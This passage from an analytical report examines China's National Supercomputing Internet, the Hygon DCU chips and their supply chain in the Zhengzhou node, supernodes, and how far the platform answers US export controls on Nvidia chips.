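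*A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) shows what moving such a code can involve. The researchers, some of whom work at the national supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou, adapted FBPIC, a Python program that simulates how lasers accelerate particles in plasma. FBPIC used a tool called Numba to turn its calculations into CUDA kernels. Numba's developers had stopped maintaining its support for AMD-style chips, so the researchers rewrote the most demanding kernels in C and C++, using only features that CUDA and HIP share. The new version gave almost the same answers on Nvidia chips and DCUs. In one test against a known solution, the largest error was 7.41% on both.

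Getting the program to run well took more work. Choosing a better block size for each kernel cut the time per simulation step on the DCU from 149 to 113 milliseconds. Four DCUs ran a fixed problem only 1.88 times as fast as one. When the researchers enlarged the problem along with the number of cards, four DCUs did 2.72 times the work of one, or 68% of the ideal. They attributed the shortfall to communication between servers and time spent waiting for other cards. Four cards is a tiny test and FBPIC exchanges a lot of data, so the result shouldn't be extended to the whole Zhengzhou cluster. The researchers' speed-up of 1.32 to 1.54 times over the original program was measured on an Nvidia V100, so it doesn't show how a DCU compares with an Nvidia chip.

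AI models need adapting too. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (Chen, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that edits and tests the software for running a model on a particular chip. The researchers used it to get DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, working on Hygon's K100AI. They note that a model that works in the standard version of this software can fail in the version a chipmaker maintains. New models can also need expert work on older Nvidia hardware, such as the A800 used in the paper's other two cases, although Nvidia users have far more existing code to draw on.

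The best public comparison of training speed is for Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhou and She report that a cluster built by Huawei and the AI company iFlytek at first trained models at about 30% of the efficiency of a similarly sized Nvidia cluster. Engineers raised this to between 84% and 93% on the same hardware by improving the operators and the way they divided up the work. Weak early results on a DCU may therefore also be a poor guide to what the chip can eventually do.

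By October 2026, developers had optimised more than 300 important applications for the Sugon 8000, the company's 100,000-card system, and over 20 of these applications ran on the whole machine, according to *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026). A customer whose program isn't among the 300 may still face the kind of work that FBPIC required.

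### Who makes the chips

Hygon designs its processors and pays other companies to manufacture, package and test them. Its annual report ranks its five largest suppliers without naming them, so the report doesn't show whether the DCU is made in China. Hygon does say it has built a complete domestic supply chain for packaging.

Hygon also warns investors that it depends on a small number of chip factories, packaging firms, design-software vendors and owners of licensed designs. Some would be hard to replace, and Hygon says its place on the Entity List could lead suppliers to stop working with it. The warning shows that Hygon doesn't regard its supply as safe from US rules. It doesn't prove that the suppliers are foreign, because a Chinese factory with American equipment also has to consider those rules.

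Memory is another weak point. According to Hygon's annual report, the DCU has built-in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and America's Micron have dominated this market, and the United States restricted sales of such memory to China in December 2024. Hygon doesn't identify its supplier in the report, but it could be using stock bought earlier or a newer Chinese source.

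Chinese computers can also still contain foreign parts outside the accelerator. Sugon told the exchange that it still planned to replace switch chips from the American company Broadcom in its all-flash storage systems. It described this as a step towards using more domestic components, and expected no significant technical difficulty.

Hygon doesn't disclose how many DCUs it makes, but its accounts suggest that supply was tight in 2025. It sold almost 99% of its output and reported a shortage of packaging and testing capacity, which raised its costs. Its advance payments to suppliers more than doubled to 2.9 billion yuan, which Hygon attributed to long delivery times and strategic stockpiling.

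One customer accounted for 57% of Hygon's sales that year, or 8.1 billion yuan. Hygon describes the buyer only as a related party with a special project. Sugon is the obvious candidate because it has close ties to Hygon and was preparing the first 30,000 cards for Zhengzhou at the time. If so, the platform's main site took a large part of Hygon's output, and further growth depends on how quickly Hygon's suppliers can expand.

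### Making up for slower chips

Chinese companies have turned to supernodes partly because they lack access to the most advanced chip manufacturing. Supernodes connect many chips to make up for the slower speed of each one. Mengying Tao of the consultancy Sinolytics calls this "a workaround, not a cure", and thinks China still needs better manufacturing, packaging and software.

The builders reply that computing now depends on the whole system. Li Bin told 环球网 that the processors limit how well a large system can perform, but a poor network can reduce its performance to nothing. Zhou Tao, who runs Lenovo's server business in China, said in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) that his company's supernode was over 30% more efficient than ordinary servers because its accelerators were connected directly. Nvidia also sells supernodes, so they can't be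 only a remedy for slow chips.

According to 环球网, communication takes up 30% to 50% of the time in distributed training. Even a network that removed all of this delay would make training at most 1.4 to 2 times as fast. At best, this would make up for a chip half as fast as its rival, but only if the rival's network stayed slow. Against an Nvidia cluster with an equally good network, Sugon would still need about twice as many cards to match the H100, along with the space, electricity and repairs they require.

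Customers have so far bought much smaller systems than the ones on show. Zhou and She found that most supernodes in use in China had fewer than 100 cards. Peng Li, chief technology officer of the Chinese chip company MetaX, told them that 64 cards were enough for many current models and that a larger supernode could add unnecessary cost. Peng thought China could generally build clusters of about 10,000 cards, but that keeping a network stable at 100,000 would be far harder.

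## Whether the platform is an answer to the controls

People who call the National Supercomputing Internet China's answer to the export controls may mean that China built it because of the controls, that it uses Chinese chips because of them, or that it makes up for the chips China can't buy. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the platform could ease a chip shortage even if China would have built it without the controls.

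### Why China built it

The best evidence that the controls mattered is in the preface to the consortium's 2024 white paper, written that February by Qian Depei, who leads the project's expert group. Qian warned of "increasingly serious external restrictions and blockade". He thought China should respond by getting more out of software and applications, and aim to lead the world in what its supercomputers achieve rather than in how fast they are. He presented the platform as a task that arose amid these restrictions and AI's growing demand for computing.

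Qian helped plan the platform, and the explanation is plausible because an application store and a shared stock of machines make sense if faster chips are hard to get.

The consortium gives the controls less prominence in the main text. It lists six challenges for Chinese supercomputing: demand from AI, competition from cloud services, the need to link different kinds of machines, the lack of a business model for so many centres, the difficulty of moving data and, last, the trade and technology conflict with the United States. In discussing the conflict, it writes of "chokepoints" in chips and basic software, using a Chinese expression for being held by the neck.

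Most of these problems would exist even if China could buy any chip it wanted. Supercomputing centres worked separately, and small companies found them hard to use. The centres sold machine time, but customers often wanted a finished application. The consortium also worried that Chinese supercomputing relied heavily on foreign software, and hoped that a marketplace would give Chinese developers more customers and quicker feedback. The Entity List covers software as well as hardware, so this aim may partly reflect US restrictions, but it has little to do with the 2022 limits on chips.

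The idea of linking the centres is also much older than those limits. A state research programme connected five centres in a prototype network in 1999–2000, which led to CNGrid. The later steps are easier to follow beside the US restrictions:

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | CNGrid opens | |
| February 2015 | | Adds the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List |
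| July 2017 | The national centre in Jinan proposes a "supercomputing internet" joining six national centres | |
| June 2019 | | Adds Sugon to the Entity List |
| July 2019 | The science ministry proposes a national network for sharing supercomputers | |
| April 2021 | | Adds seven more supercomputing bodies, including the centres in Jinan and Zhengzhou |
| October 2022 | | Restricts advanced chips for all of China |
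| April 2023 | The science ministry launches the platform | |

The Jinan centre proposed the idea for the platform, under almost the same name, five years before the October 2022 rule, so the rule can't be its origin. US pressure in general is harder to rule out, because three large Chinese centres were already on the Entity List by 2017. The ministry made its own proposal a month after Sugon was listed, but it did so at an event marking 40 years of Chinese supercomputing, so the timing may be a coincidence.

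The 2022 rule might instead explain why the ministry finally acted on the idea six months later. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the rule and the launch, and the consortium cites ChatGPT as an example of the AI that was driving up demand. The dates alone can't show whether the ministry was responding to the rule, to this demand, or to both.

Countries with free access to American chips have built similar networks. In 1986 the US National Science Foundation set up a network that gave researchers across the country access to six supercomputer centres, and the Department of Energy began one for its own laboratories. The European Union started its joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, in 2018, and by January 2024 it managed machines in nine countries. Japan's network joins 15 centres with several kinds of processor. According to the consortium, governments pay for large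 supercomputers because one can easily cost more than $100 million, and they therefore want many people to use them.

These foreign networks mainly serve research and aren't online shops. The consortium looked to app stores and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft as models for the commercial side. China would therefore probably have built some version of the platform even without the controls. The controls made an existing plan more urgent and increased its emphasis on Chinese software.

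### Why it uses Chinese chips

Lack of supply is enough to explain the core node in Zhengzhou. Sugon was put on the US Entity List in 2019, so it would have needed an alternative to Nvidia even without the 2022 rule. It also had commercial reasons to want one, since it is a major shareholder in Hygon and profits from that company's success. Hygon began developing server processors in 2016, using designs licensed from the American company AMD.

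Since 2025, Chinese policy has pushed in the same direction. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report of 5 November, describes guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on projects further along case by case. At least one project, in a north-western province, stopped before construction began.

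The Reuters report relies on two unnamed sources, who didn't identify the regulators or know whether the guidance applied nationwide. Later articles that describe a national ban, such as *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root* from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cite the same report, so they don't confirm it. The guidance is credible, but its reach is uncertain. It also came too late to explain Zhengzhou's first clusters, which began trial operation only three months later.

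There is stronger evidence that Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington had allowed, because three newsrooms reported it from their own sources:

- The Information reported that officials had asked some technology companies to halt orders for Nvidia's H200, according to Fortune (2026) on 8 January.
- Bloomberg reported that Beijing would soon allow commercial purchases but would still bar government agencies, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure, according to The Decoder (2026) on the same day.
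- Reuters reported later that month that customs officers had been told to keep the H200 out, and that officials had told companies not to buy it unless necessary. One source called this "basically a ban for now" in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Beijing had already blocked sales of the weaker H20 in practice from about August 2025.

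The sources gave Reuters no official reason. Beijing may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in talks with Washington.

Beijing restricted purchases of Nvidia chips, but the restrictions were flexible. Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* cites two people with direct knowledge who described plans to approve small purchases to relieve a shortage. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a February memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, mentions reports that Beijing sometimes made approval conditional on buying Chinese chips as well, under a "70:30" ratio. Shipments still hadn't begun in June, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026).

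By the autumn some chips were reaching China. Nvidia's Hopper sales to China totalled $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, enough to buy about 90,000 H200s at the price of $27,000 each that Reuters reported in January. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million.

Either government's policy alone is enough to keep the core node on Chinese chips. Beijing's reported rules would probably keep Nvidia chips out of a state-backed site like Zhengzhou even if Washington lifted all its controls, and Sugon would still be on the Entity List if Beijing dropped its rules. Private companies are in a different position, since Washington has been willing to license the H200 for some of them and Beijing's approval has often been harder to get.

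Beijing's policy is partly a reaction to US controls, because a country that has lost access to a supplier has good reason not to depend on it again. But the aim is older, as the state programme that funded CNGrid was set up in 1986 to develop Chinese high technology.

### How the platform is described to different audiences

Chinese officials often call the aim *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". The phrase is broad, because China can gain more control over a system without replacing every foreign part. The consortium wanted an independent Chinese ecosystem of hardware and software, but in its white paper it also covered Intel and AMD processors and noted that Nvidia had the largest share of the accelerator market.

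At a press conference on 31 July 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, presented the core node as a model project. According to 赵, it highlighted "tens of thousands of domestic AI chips" in stable operation. The message to ordinary users emphasized price. In an article on the 9 July launch, 赵 wrote that researchers would get a "low-cost start" and didn't mention foreign restrictions. Investors get a more cautious message. Hygon, for example, warned that it could lose suppliers.

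English-language state media use both themes. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (20 July 2026), which is about the wider national network, described a plan to make computing "a basic public utility" and said it would also strengthen self-reliance. In October Wang and Ma ran a photograph of Sugon's 100,000-card system with a caption calling it "fully homegrown".

The contrast with the United States is sharpest in foreign headlines. In April 2026 The Star ran a South China Morning Post story, *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months*, with a headline that ended "using no US chips". The state broadcaster had said only that the accelerators in one cluster were domestic. The story does quote a similar political message from the official newspaper Beijing Daily, that researchers were "no longer subject to external control".

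Some headlines are about a different project. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) covers a draft plan for a national network of data centres in which Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology. The platform may become part of that network, but the 80% target doesn't describe the platform's current machines.

These differences reflect what each audience cares about more than why China built the platform. Qian's preface is better evidence of motive than the headlines, because Qian wrote it partly to get the consortium's members to agree on what they were building.

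### Whether it makes up for the missing chips

Critics argue that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers more than they have hurt Chinese AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has told the Trump administration that the United States benefits when Chinese AI depends on American hardware. Nvidia says its share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero by November 2025. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument doesn't depend on it. DeepLearning.AI also argues that US policy spurred Chinese investment and innovation rather than constraining China.

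The case rests on how much work it takes to change chips. Wu Zongyou, a vice-president of Hygon, said in *863计划40年* (Li, 2026) that manufacturers had been slow to adopt Chinese chips because they feared something would go wrong. Hygon spent more than a year adapting software with China's three big oil companies, and its staff made nearly 300 visits to their sites. Few customers would go through this if they could keep buying Nvidia chips. Once they have, they have less reason to go back, and the next customer can reuse some of the work. By July 2026 Chinese companies were moving their spending to domestic suppliers, according to *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026).

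Supporters of the controls reply that a growing domestic industry can still leave China far short of what it needs. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called for tighter rules, arguing that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its best-known models largely on Nvidia chips that were legal only because the United States had been slow to restrict them. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. IFP also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled enough foreign components for only about a million of its Ascend 910C chips.

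Two reports from 2026 support the view that China is short of chips. On 27 September, The Information reported that the industry ministry might let some companies buy a new Nvidia workstation chip because Chinese AI companies were straining to find enough computing power (Liu, *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*). In November, Downing put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million (2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). If Chinese chips met the demand, Beijing would have little reason to consider exceptions, and buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers.

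Tang and Tran's memo complicates both positions. They think H200 sales would relieve China's shortage in the short term, which supports the claim that the controls were limiting Chinese AI. But they see no sign that the sales would weaken China's drive to replace American chips. Huang's policy may therefore have come too late to keep China dependent, even if the controls did speed up that drive.

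The two camps also disagree about the time frame that matters. A temporary shortage could be worthwhile even if it creates stronger Chinese competitors, provided the next few years of AI development matter most, but it probably isn't if the competition lasts for decades.

The platform is weak evidence that the controls sped up China's self-reliance. It shows that Sugon could build a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators after being cut off from American suppliers, and it gives Hygon's chips many users. But Sugon was developing Chinese hardware before the United States added it to the Entity List, and its choices don't show what a company that could buy Nvidia chips would do.

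The platform's size gives a clearer answer on the shortage. If Sugon's published speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, one of its cards is about half as fast as an H200. This allows a rough comparison:

| | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|
| 100,000 cards in Zhengzhou | 50,000 |
| All 250,000 cards on the platform, if they were equally fast | 125,000 |
| Extra work from raising the whole platform's utilisation from 30% to 60% | 37,500 running constantly |
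| H200s that US rules might allow China to buy, as Tang and Tran report | just under 1 million |
| H200s that Chinese companies had ordered, as Reuters reported | over 2 million |

The comparison ignores memory and software, and the platform's older cards are probably slower. Companies may also have ordered more H200s than they needed, expecting to receive only some of them. Even so, the entire platform would match only about 6% of those orders, and better sharing would add less than 2%. Pooling can help a university without doing much to ease a national shortage.

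The much larger national plan wouldn't close the gap quickly either. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) calculates the plan's budget at about $60 billion a year, compared with the $760 billion the biggest US cloud companies were due to spend in 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because the Chinese figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and data centres cost less to build there.

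Scientists have more to gain from the platform than the big AI companies do. Beijing Daily credits the Zhengzhou cluster with making protein-folding simulations between a thousand and a million times faster. A gain that large must come mostly from new methods, such as using AI to replace part of the simulation, rather than from the chips. But researchers still need machines to run those methods, and several of China's national supercomputing centres can't buy American ones.

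For everyone else, full pooling is a long way off. Gao Wen of Pengcheng Laboratory told a conference in July 2026 that about 70% of China's computing resources were in a shared database. He expected companies to start coordinating work internally or with partners over the next five years. Moving jobs freely between providers, without users noticing where they run, could take another decade or two.
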